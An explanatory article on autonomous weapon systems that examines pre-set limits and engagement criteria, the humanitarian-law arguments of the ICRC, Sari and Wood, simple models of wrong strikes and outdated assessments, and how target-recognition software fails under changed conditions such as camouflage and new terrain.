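# Pre-set limits and minimum engagement criteria for autonomous weapons: where they work and where they do not

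## What pre-set limits and engagement criteria are

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons have existed for decades and include naval mines, guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and missiles that home in on enemy radar. Armed forces usually set limits in advance on what the weapon may strike, over what area, for how long and under which conditions. These pre-set limits greatly help a commander foresee the result.

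Many people who work on the subject accept pre-set limits as adequate at sea, in air defence and against radars, but doubt them in ground combat. Dividing the problem by domain (sea, air or land) may be wrong, because ground combat also tends to involve different targets, more civilians and a greater chance that something changes between launch and strike. Any of these could explain the difficulty better than the domain itself.

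The US directive on autonomy in weapons defines the category in almost the words used above, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that its definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, takes the same view. Under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a very simple device can be highly autonomous in its targeting. A pressure mine therefore counts as an autonomous weapon, while a remotely piloted drone with an excellent camera does not. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) find the standard definition too broad for most purposes, since read literally it includes combat dogs, but they keep its core in their own definition.

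An autonomous weapon is still an autonomous weapon when people set limits on it. The UN's expert group on these weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), provisionally agreed in its *Rolling Text* (2025) that this holds when a human operator sets the parameters of the weapon's targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair confirmed in September 2026 that a system that picks its own objects from a given class remains an autonomous weapon.

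### From sensor reading to strike

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses what kind of thing to strike, but the time and place of the strike depend on what the weapon's sensors detect, whereas a gunner firing a shell chooses both. *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, draws this contrast and describes a sequence common to all such weapons. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a mechanism or computer compares the data with a stored set of conditions, called the target profile. If they match, the weapon applies force at that time and place.

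In a landmine the whole sequence is mechanical. A weight presses on a plate, a spring compresses and the charge explodes. Its target profile is anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, or about 150 kilograms for a mine meant for vehicles. Other weapons rely on the shape of a vehicle's heat signature, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile.

A mine triggered by weights above 10 kilograms is designed to hit soldiers, but its sensor can register only weight, so a farmer or a cow will also set it off. Article 36 therefore distinguishes between the things a commander means to hit and the things that fit the weapon's target profile. The two sets never coincide exactly, and the size of the mismatch varies a great deal. A profile based on the acoustic signature of one particular warship captures little else, whereas a profile based on engine heat captures civilian vehicles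 as well as armoured ones.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what is in the area. Suppose a weapon with a single warhead seeks engine heat and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in its path. Among four armoured vehicles and sixteen civilian cars, it has a one-in-five chance of hitting a military vehicle. Without the cars, the same weapon would be certain to hit one. Narrowing the profile would also help, but the weapon would then ignore a real target whose readings were slightly off.

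### The kinds of limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, lists the restrictions that users and designers can impose. The most basic is on the type of target. Lawyers distinguish objects that are military by nature from objects that become targets only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) puts missiles, tanks, military radars and warships in the first class. Its example of the second is a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily but has returned to purely civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Because these include tanks, this limit alone would not rule out attacks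 on land targets.

Limits on area and duration work together, because the longer a mobile weapon runs, the more ground it covers and the older the user's information about that ground becomes. The relevant time and area are those in which the weapon may strike in response to a sensor reading. If a munition flies for an hour but searches only during the last few minutes, those few minutes are the relevant duration for most purposes.

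A cap on the number of engagements matters whenever the profile can produce a false match, since each further strike is another opportunity for error. Warhead size also matters because the user may not know exactly where the explosion will happen, and that uncertainty is more dangerous if the warhead scatters fragments over a wide area.

Users can also restrict the weapons to certain situations, such as places without civilians or defence against incoming projectiles that leave people too little time to react. They can add a no-strike list of mapped schools and hospitals. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that staffs should use a checklist to set most restrictions for each mission, because sweeping prohibitions would make the weapons less useful. "Pre-set" can therefore mean set by an engineer years before the battle or by a planning officer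 the same morning.

Finally, a limit must specify what the weapon does when it reaches the edge of its area, runs out of time or malfunctions. It may abort the mission, return to a set place or destroy itself. It may also refer the decision to a person, as robotic sentry guns do when they detect a target. Referral needs a communication link, which an enemy can jam, and it works as a limit only if the weapon does not strike without an answer.

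### Three groups of control

Boulanin and colleagues sort the available measures into three groups, only one of which consists wholly of pre-set limits.

| Group of control | Examples | Fixed before activation? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's parameters of use | Target type, area, duration, effects, fail-safe behaviour | Yes |
| The environment | Choosing an area without civilians; exclusion zones, barriers, warnings | Partly |
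| Human–machine interaction | Watching the weapon, vetoing a strike, switching the weapon off | No, though designers must provide the means in advance |

Control of the environment is partly set before activation and partly maintained while the weapon is active. Before activation, a naval commander can declare a stretch of water closed to civilian shipping and limit the weapon to that area. But civilian ships may still be there, and keeping them out takes warnings and enforcement for as long as the weapon is active. If those lapse, the weapon can stay within its set area and still endanger civilian ships there.

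The study does not treat parameters as sufficient by themselves. Under its approach, users would combine all three groups of controls in every foreseeable scenario, in a mix that depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the people in charge. The study allows that a weapon aimed only at objects might do without live supervision in some narrow circumstances, provided the other controls give enough certainty that protected people and objects are not at risk. It makes no such exception for weapons aimed at people.

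### Minimum engagement criteria

Several limits can be joined into a single test. Minimum engagement criteria, as a working term, are the conditions that must all hold before the weapon may fire. In symbols:

$$\text{force allowed} = P \land A \land T \land N \land \lnot Y$$

Here *P* means that the sensor reading matches the target profile, *A* that the object is inside the permitted area, *T* that the time window is open and *N* that the weapon has engagements left. *Y* means that the sensors register a listed protected object nearby, and the sign before it means "not". The symbol ∧ means "and", so the weapon withholds force if any condition fails. For example, it does not fire at an object slightly outside the area, however closely the object matches the profile. Adding a condition can only make the weapon fire less often, which reduces both mistaken and successful strikes.

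A weapon with these five conditions and one permitted strike might meet four objects in turn. The first matches the profile but is outside the area, so the weapon does not strike. The second is a genuine target inside the area, but bad weather has distorted the reading, so *P* fails and the target escapes. The third satisfies everything except that a protected object registers close by, so the weapon again holds fire. The fourth satisfies all five conditions, and the weapon strikes. It would have struck even if the crew had just climbed out with their hands up, because all five conditions would still have been true.

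The negative condition calls for particular caution because sensors can fail to register a protected object that is present. Article 36, which discusses profiles of the form "x, unless the proximity of y or z", also raises a legal concern. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless evidence indicates otherwise, while a list of recognisable exceptions puts the burden on civilians to resemble something on the list. Ambulances, for example, vary in shape and do not always show their markings. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because there are few kinds of protected object in that setting and they appear to sensors in known ways.

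Criteria differ from rules of engagement, which are orders to people about when they may use force. These orders can rely on a soldier to interpret a phrase like "hostile intent". Planners may turn parts of them, such as the permitted area, into criteria, but the rest has no equivalent in sensor data. Boulanin and colleagues accordingly list target profiles and rules of engagement as separate items in mission planning.

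Under human supervision, a person watches the weapon in operation and can stop it in time. According to the ICRC, this requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working means of doing so. Pre-set criteria need none of these, so they still apply when the communications link is down. A supervisor, however, can respond to things the criteria don't cover, such as someone raising their hands to surrender. But people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, so supervision does not fully make up for what the criteria leave out.

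### Reliability, predictability and the law

Reliability is how seldom a system fails. Predictability is how well its user can foresee what it will do in particular circumstances. The ICRC uses "predictability" in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the weapon works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. A well-made landmine is reliable, and it is predictable in the narrow sense because its mechanism is easy to understand. It is unpredictable in the broad sense because the soldier who buries it cannot know whom it will kill.

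Pre-set limits mostly serve broad predictability. They reduce the variety of situations the weapon can encounter without changing how it works. Some uncertainty always remains, because the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike and the user does not know in advance exactly where or when that will happen. Machine learning can also remove narrow predictability, since users often cannot tell how the software reaches its output.

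Foreseeing the outcome is also a legal matter, because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack. Under the rule of distinction, they must direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. They must not attack anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

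### The argument under test

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded and often with a human supervisor, and warns that these constraints are loosening. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a user may fairly assume at activation that whatever matches a target profile is a lawful target, if the profile captures only objects that are military by nature and the user can be reasonably certain that their nature will not change while the weapon operates. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone can support that assumption in most combat today, which they call dynamic and complex. One reason, which ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina describes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, is that modern wars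 often involve fighters without uniforms who move and hide among civilians.

The strongest form of the argument assumes that the sensors never misread a shape and every limit works as built, and holds that fixed limits still fail in ground combat. Against a warship in open water or a missile in flight, a match with the target profile is nearly enough to establish that a strike is lawful, because hardly anything civilian gives the same reading, the object stays military until impact, and the user can watch the surroundings or clear them. In a contested town, a match establishes much less. A truck that carried ammunition in the morning may be carrying a family by noon, and a man with a rifle may have decided to surrender. Whether a strike is lawful there depends on how people behave and how objects are used, and a profile of physical readings contains no condition that refers to either. Adding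 conditions helps only if some sensor can register the missing fact. A user could instead shrink the area and the time until nothing relevant can change, but then a soldier might as well aim the weapon by hand.

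## The legal and statistical reasoning for and against fixed limits

The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge whether a strike is lawful without knowing who or what the weapon will hit. The ICRC bases its legal case for strict limits on this difficulty.

The legal argument for fixed limits starts from the premise that the rules on attack bind people. A machine may carry out technical tasks, such as comparing a sensor reading with a target profile, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision. Nobody intervenes after activation, so that person must decide beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats every attack as beginning at activation, even if the strike comes hours later. It finds a precedent in the treaty rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

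The decision has to cover every strike that could follow, anywhere in the area and at any moment while the weapon is active, and allow for changes the user could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. One such constraint is that the targets' legal classification must be likely to stay the same from activation to strike.

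Taken literally, a requirement that every possible strike be lawful would rule out any weapon with a sensor, because all sensors sometimes err. The ICRC does not go that far, since elsewhere in the same paper it asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and it gives no figure. The law therefore does not settle how much risk of a wrong strike is acceptable, and much of the dispute over fixed limits depends on the answer.

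### Which targets keep their status

To be a lawful target, an object must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A missile in flight or an enemy warship meets this test almost anywhere. The ICRC gives two reasons for confidence about such targets: their contribution to the fighting varies little with context, and they are usually easy to tell from civilian objects. For example, a weapon set to attack objects that match the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship.

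Whether an object remains a military target and whether a sensor can recognize it are separate questions. A hotel that houses troops for a week is easy to find on a map, but it may become an ordinary hotel again on the day they leave. A tank remains a military target, but some anti-tank sensors confuse it with construction machinery. A utility truck that soldiers have taken over presents both problems, because they may hand it back and because it looks like the trucks in which civilians flee. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross is harder still, because it is a target on account of their intentions, which no sensor aimed at the bridge can detect.

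Pre-set criteria cannot reliably determine whether a person may lawfully be attacked. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to keep or sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. The two thefts can look identical to any sensor. A soldier's legal status can also change within seconds, through a wound or a surrender. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

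These arguments apply both on land and at sea, because tanks are military by nature, just as warships are. By the ICRC's reasoning, a column of tanks may be a suitable target for an autonomous weapon, but a fishing boat carrying ammunition is not.

### Counting wrong strikes

A short formula shows how much the surroundings matter when the weapon stays the same:

$$E = d \times A \times q$$

*E* is the expected number of wrong strikes, *d* the number of non-targets per square kilometre, *A* the area searched in square kilometres and *q* the chance that a non-target meets all the engagement criteria. The figures below are hypothetical; real values of *q* have to come from tests.

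| | Open sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Non-targets per square kilometre (*d*) | 0.01 | 50 |
| Area searched (*A*) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a non-target meets all criteria (*q*) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected wrong strikes (*E*) | 0.001 | 5 |

At sea, the user can expect one wrong strike in a thousand missions. In the town, the same weapon with the same error rate would make an average of five wrong strikes per mission if it carried enough warheads. To reduce that to one in a thousand missions, the user could shrink the search area to 0.02 square kilometres, a square about 140 metres on each side, or engineers could improve the criteria until only one non-target in five million met them.

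A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage but does not make each strike more likely to hit a lawful target. Suppose three enemy vehicles are also in the area and each has a 90% chance of meeting the criteria, which gives 2.7 lawful matches on average. In the town, where there are also five wrong matches, about two matches in three are wrong, so a weapon with a single warhead that strikes the first match it meets will hit the wrong thing more often than not. At sea, only about one match in 2,700 is wrong.

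Armed forces disagree about how sure an attacker has to be that a target is lawful. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) compares the standards in national military manuals in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Norway's manual requires that a person or object be more likely than not a lawful target, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The weapon in the town fails even the Norwegian test, while the weapon at sea would meet any of these standards by a wide margin.

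The formula's assumptions hold better in some places than in others. It assumes that non-targets are spread evenly, but a column of refugees can put hundreds of people on one stretch of road in an otherwise empty district. It also assumes that the weapon examines each object once. A loitering munition may scan the same car twenty times, and if each scan had an independent 0.001 chance of a false match, the total chance would rise to nearly 2% per car. The expected number of false matches in the town would then rise from five to almost a hundred, not counting vehicles that drove in during the flight.

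Errors also tend to share a cause. Five expected wrong strikes might all come from one model of combine harvester that the sensor mistakes for an armoured vehicle. Where farmers use that model, the weapon strikes every one it meets, and elsewhere it strikes none, so the average is a poor guide to any one mission. The enemy can also raise the error rate. The ICRC points out that hacking, false signals and other countermeasures make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime, so a value of *q* measured on a test range is probably too low.

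Finally, the formula counts only things struck by mistake. It leaves out civilians near a correctly identified tank, whose likely deaths the user must weigh under the rule of proportionality. The ICRC considers this especially hard in cities, partly because damage to critical infrastructure can harm people far from the explosion. A user who doesn't know which tank the weapon will strike, or where, can estimate civilian harm only in general terms.

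### How an assessment ages

Even a perfect assessment of the area starts to go out of date when the weapon leaves. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, in a 2021 SIPRI study that Sari cites, treated it as an open question how long an assessment made before activation stays valid. The ICRC doesn't give a number of hours either, but it says the risk of relevant change grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how dynamic the situation is.

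If a relevant fact changes at a constant average rate of *r* times an hour, the chance that it has changed at least once after *t* hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

The formula comes from dividing the time into many short slices, each with the same small chance of a change. Multiplying the chances that nothing changes in each slice gives $e^{-rt}$, so the chance of at least one change is $1 - e^{-rt}$.

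Suppose, again for illustration, that a relevant fact changes on average once in a hundred hours in a quiet setting (*r* = 0.01) and once every two hours in a contested town (*r* = 0.5). After two hours, the chance that the assessment is out of date is about 2% in the quiet setting and 63% in the town. To keep the risk at 2%, a user in the town could rely on the assessment for just under two and a half minutes.

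When several facts matter, the chance that at least one has changed is higher than the chance for any single fact. If twenty vehicles are in the area and each is as stable as the fact in the quiet setting, there is a 33% chance that at least one has changed status after two hours. This is why the ICRC's demand to judge every possible strike becomes so burdensome over a large area, even if no single object is likely to change.

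The formula's weakest assumption is that the rate of change is constant. Change in war comes in bursts, and the weapon's own first strike may set one off, as crews abandon their vehicles and residents run into the street. Some changes also follow a timetable. If a school lets its pupils out at three o'clock, the planner can end the time window at half past two, which is far better than treating their departure as random. Other changes reverse, as when a bus that has dropped off its troops picks up more. The formula also assumes that nobody looks again. Each time a supervisor with a clear view and a working link checks the scene, the elapsed time resets to zero, so supervision is most useful where *r* is high.

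### What stricter criteria cost

Each added condition blocks some lawful strikes along with the mistaken ones, and a rough calculation shows how many. If the conditions work independently and each lets through 90% of lawful targets and 10% of everything else, the results for the town in the earlier example would be as follows.

| Number of conditions | Lawful targets that meet all of them | Non-targets that meet all of them | Expected wrong strikes |
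|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 500 |
| 3 | 73% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 59% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 48% | 1 in 10 million | 0.0005 |

The weapon is safer to use in the town with seven conditions than it was on the open sea with three, but it now ignores more than half of the targets its user wants destroyed. A commander will be tempted to loosen the criteria or keep the weapon flying longer, which gives the assessment more time to become outdated. It is also too generous to assume that the conditions are independent, because a harvester that resembles a tank in its heat is more likely than other machines to resemble one in its size and engine noise.

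Extra conditions also do not help when no sensor can detect that a target is protected. Suppose a crew has surrendered by radio but is still in its tank. With three conditions, the tank has a 73% chance of meeting them all, the same as any other tank. Requiring seven lowers the chance to 48%, but only because the weapon becomes worse at finding tanks in general. The value of *q* is hundreds of times higher for the surrendered crew's tank than for a passing car.

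### How much of the choice people make beforehand

The ICRC's argument requires people to finish their legal work by the time they activate the weapon. Sari argues that they cannot, starting from how armed forces choose targets in practice. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, the alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Analysts then study candidates, lawyers and commanders remove some and rank the rest, and the crew confirms just before firing that the object in front of them is the listed target. Each stage applies criteria that narrow the pool. An autonomous weapon takes over only the end of this process, because people have already fixed the category of target, the profile and how closely a sensor reading must match that profile.

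Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that this particular object is the one to be attacked. With the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars, the operator completes the legal task before launch by determining that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The munition does at least part of the other three when it detects a signal, compares it with a stored library and selects one emitter to attack. Sari considers the munition's share modest, because the signal that triggers the strike is also the feature that defines the target category, and the Harpy attacks as soon as it finds a match.

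For contrast, Sari describes a hypothetical use of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, in which it searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. In standard use, the operator assigns it a particular target. In the hypothetical, it would identify targets by learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, rank the possible targets, and track the selected one until impact. Both weapons would be searching for military equipment on land, so the domain and the legal class of target are the same. The SPICE-250's task is harder because its target profile is less direct and more time passes between recognition and strike.

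Sari argues against the ICRC that the duty of verification concerns the specific object under attack. No such object exists yet when the weapon is activated, so the duty cannot be met until the weapon has found one. Anyone who also holds that a machine may never make a legal assessment would have to conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most governments believe. Sari would drop the ban on delegating legal assessments to machines and ask whether a given machine can perform each task to the standard the law sets for people.

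This is a good objection to the ICRC's account of timing, but it does little to weaken the case for limits. Even if the machine completes the verification, its user needs evidence that it will do so well enough in that particular place, and tests against radars in a desert are weak evidence of how it will perform against guns in a suburb. Limits on target, area and time keep the mission close to the conditions in which the evidence was gathered. The ICRC also accepts that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution, and that users should keep their information current during the attack as far as feasible. It therefore expects some of the work to continue after activation.

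Proportionality raises the same difficulty, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against military gain until there is a target. Sari sees three options: the weapon can send what it has found to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Involving a person slows the attack, and Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules for a machine to apply. Breaking off is another pre-set criterion and requires less advanced technology, but it would make the weapon much less useful, and in a built-up area the weapon could hardly avoid every risk to civilian property.

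### Whether foreseeable mistakes make an attack unlawful

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Nathan Wood, Texas National Security Review, 2026) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war, agrees that the law restricts when, where and under what limits armed forces may use these weapons, but denies that it supports a blanket ban on any existing or near-future kind. Wood argues that the law regulates attacks, and that bombs cannot tell targets apart either, so the test should be whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

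The ICRC and Wood disagree about civilian vehicles. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy troop carriers if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Wood discusses an anti-tank weapon used near heavy construction vehicles and thinks the attack may still be lawful if destroying the armour is critical, no available weapon is more discriminate and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage. Five expected wrong strikes in a town would therefore be enough to make an attack indiscriminate under the ICRC's view, while Wood would have the commander weigh them against the advantage.

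Wood develops the point with an imaginary enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work there, and Wood supposes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would normally require the attacker to use the drone, because it is expected to kill fewer civilians.

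The comparison with the bomb is fair, and it exposes a weakness in arguments that hold autonomous weapons to a standard no other weapon meets. But the example depends on very tight limits. The drone operates in one building, and the attacker knows roughly how many civilians are inside. The drone's expected errors would be much harder to estimate if it searched a whole district for anyone who appeared to be armed.

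Wood and the ICRC also disagree about what counts as one attack. Wood treats the whole deployment as an attack on the command centre, so the cleaner with the mop is an incidental casualty. The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack, so on its view the drone has attacked a civilian. The ICRC notes that lawyers are divided on this question, both in general and for autonomous weapons. Until they agree, one lawyer may see an expected error rate as acceptable incidental harm while another sees the same rate as a series of unlawful attacks.

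### Recognising surrender and wounds

Some critics argue that a machine cannot respect surrender because it cannot read intentions. Wood replies that the law doesn't require reading intentions. It protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and it makes them responsible for being clear. Wood says machines can reliably recognise outward patterns such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands, but the evidence offered is thin. It consists of reported claims about South Korean sentry systems, with no error rates.

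The ICRC answers that the law has no single agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle can also look like one about to shoulder it. A fixed list of gestures would therefore miss some genuine surrenders, but only a test could establish whether a machine would do worse than a frightened conscript at fifty metres.

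Wood's argument about the wounded relies on the legal principle that people are judged by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see that an enemy is unconscious, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot, so the pilot is held to a lower standard. By the same reasoning, a weapon with poor sensors is not unlawful merely because it cannot recognise a wounded soldier. Taken alone, this reasoning would give armies a reason to buy worse sensors. The ICRC partly addresses this problem by arguing that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a user from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If infantry could have taken the trench and spared the wounded, the user could not cite the autonomous weapon's poor sensors as a defence.

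Both sides accept that an attacker may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity could break this rule, especially in swarms. Wood writes in a note that such weapons arguably need some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or a manner of use that avoids the problem, such as a single strike. As Wood describes it, the drone in the command centre has no such means and is expected to kill every soldier inside, so it needs at least one more engagement criterion to meet Wood's own standard.

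In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) calls recognising surrender a hard problem for robots, beginning with perception. He concedes that a weapon unable to solve it could still be ethical to use where the target has only a limited opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. He expects highly autonomous weapons, and those with long periods between release and impact, to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. Because the concession depends on how little time the target has to surrender, it could cover a short-range missile fired at a tank but not a munition that waits over a shipping lane all afternoon.

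### Domain or setting

Neither formula has a term for land, sea or air. A desert with one civilian object per hundred square kilometres gives the same 0.001 expected wrong strikes as the open sea. A busy strait with one civilian vessel per square kilometre gives 0.1, a hundred times as many. The legal argument doesn't distinguish between land, sea and air either, since it depends on whether a target's status is stable and whether civilian objects resemble it.

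The Dutch peace organisation PAX reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what existing weapons have in common. According to PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), operators can foresee what these weapons will do partly because the operators are on site, where they can notice changes and switch the weapon off. The target profiles are also simple, such as projectiles in the sky. Both conditions hold for a gun defending a ship against missiles, and they can hold equally for one defending a land base against mortar shells.

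Domain is still a rough guide, because the factors that matter tend to vary with it. Towns are on land, and so are most soldiers who might surrender on foot. But a rule that banned these weapons on land and allowed them at sea would be too strict in some cases and too lax in others. It would forbid a weapon that waits for a tank column in an empty valley and permit one that searches for ferries converted to military use in a crowded strait.

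The surrender problem also arises at sea. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists shipwreck among the conditions that put a person *hors de combat*, and Wood notes that a ship can surrender by lowering its flag. Suppose a weapon that can strike several times disables a warship and returns an hour later, when the crew has lowered the flag and is climbing into the lifeboats. The hull is still inside the permitted area and still matches the target profile, so neither limit would prevent a second strike.

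## Tests of target recognition when conditions change

A planner can write "fire only at tanks, and only above 95% confidence" into a weapon's engagement criteria. The confidence score comes from the recogniser, the software that labels what the sensor picks up, so the criterion is only as reliable as that software. The proportion of non-targets that pass the same threshold can change a great deal depending on where the weapon flies. That proportion largely determines *q* in the formula for expected wrong strikes.

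### What a confidence score means

Most current recognisers are neural networks trained on labelled pictures. A typical network gives each object a score for every label it was trained on, and the scores add up to one, for example 0.96 for "tank", 0.03 for "lorry" and 0.01 for "car". A network with only these three labels must also use them to score a combine harvester, and may well give it 0.96 for "tank".

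A recogniser is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of its predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct, according to the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). Engineers check this by grouping test pictures by score and counting the correct answers in each group, and they can rescale scores that are too high. Both steps need pictures like those the weapon will meet. According to the same survey, calibration often fails when the pictures differ, and the scores may become too high or too low by amounts that vary with the object's class and size. Researchers have long tested calibration methods mainly on data that resemble the training data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). Published figures therefore tend to show calibration under favourable conditions.

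A change in conditions can make a network's confidence much less reliable, even in an easy task. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an experiment with a network that reads single digits, where there were only ten possible labels and no one was trying to disguise the images. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points on the kinds of images it had trained on, but about 16 points on a different collection of digits.

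Scores can also mislead when every picture looks like the training pictures and only the mix of objects has changed. Suppose engineers calibrate a recogniser on equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles. Of the objects that score 0.95, 95 in 100 are tanks, which makes the odds 19 to 1. In a district with a hundred civilian vehicles for every tank, the odds fall to 19 to 100, and only about 16% of the objects with that score are tanks. Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix in advance, but they don't know it for a road that refugees may be using.

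### Two older American results

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes a US Air Force test of an experimental program for recognising missiles, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time. The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a forecast by the testers. A rule to fire only above 85% confidence would probably have stopped few of the mistakes. Simpson gave no sample size, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the account doesn't show which change caused the errors.

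Maven is the US military's system for finding targets in satellite and other imagery. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its training data came mostly from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, adds that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also did poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

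These figures come from journalists, describe early systems and have no published methods, so they are little evidence of what a recogniser can do now. The fall from 70% to 30% is still relevant to the question of domain, because both places were on land and the background alone was apparently enough to more than halve the success rate.

### Camouflage, weather and viewing angle

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by the Dutch research organisation TNO. The researchers trained a recogniser on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those kinds under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface but leaves its shape visible. In a second version, they used an image-editing model to add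 artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs.

The scores below are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. A recogniser scores higher the more accurately it finds objects, labels them and marks their outlines with boxes, so a score of 57 does not mean that the software recognised 57% of the vehicles.

| Test photographs | Number | Trained without camouflage | With artificial camouflage added |
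|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |

Camouflage lowered the recogniser's score by about 30 points. Training on the artificial pictures recovered 13 of those points without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles, since laying plain black bars over the training pictures also raised the score, to 62.6. The editing model imitated multi-spectral camouflage poorly, and its pictures did not improve recognition of it. After the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures made from real examples, the multi-spectral score rose to as much as 79.8, but the overall score for that version was only 64.9. Engineers can prepare a recogniser this way only if they know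 how the enemy will camouflage its vehicles.

The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were easy to see but similar types were hard to tell apart. Confusing a T-90 with a Leopard 2 could mean a strike on one's own side. But the test had no separate class for civilian vehicles, so it gives no value for *q*. A weapon that overlooks a tank under branches wastes a mission but harms nobody by mistake. A commander near a village would need to know how often the weapon mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a howitzer, which the test did not measure. At least one Ukrainian weapon maker seems to take camouflage into account, telling Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged".

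Still, engineers can now adapt a recogniser to a new theatre with much less data than the early Maven models needed, and can artificially create some of the conditions they have no pictures of. According to the review of Manson's book, training a single early Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Stein and colleagues needed 24 photographs of each vehicle type, because their recogniser had already learned from large general collections. Their task was also simpler, since a close-up of a tank is far easier to recognise than a few pixels in a satellite image.

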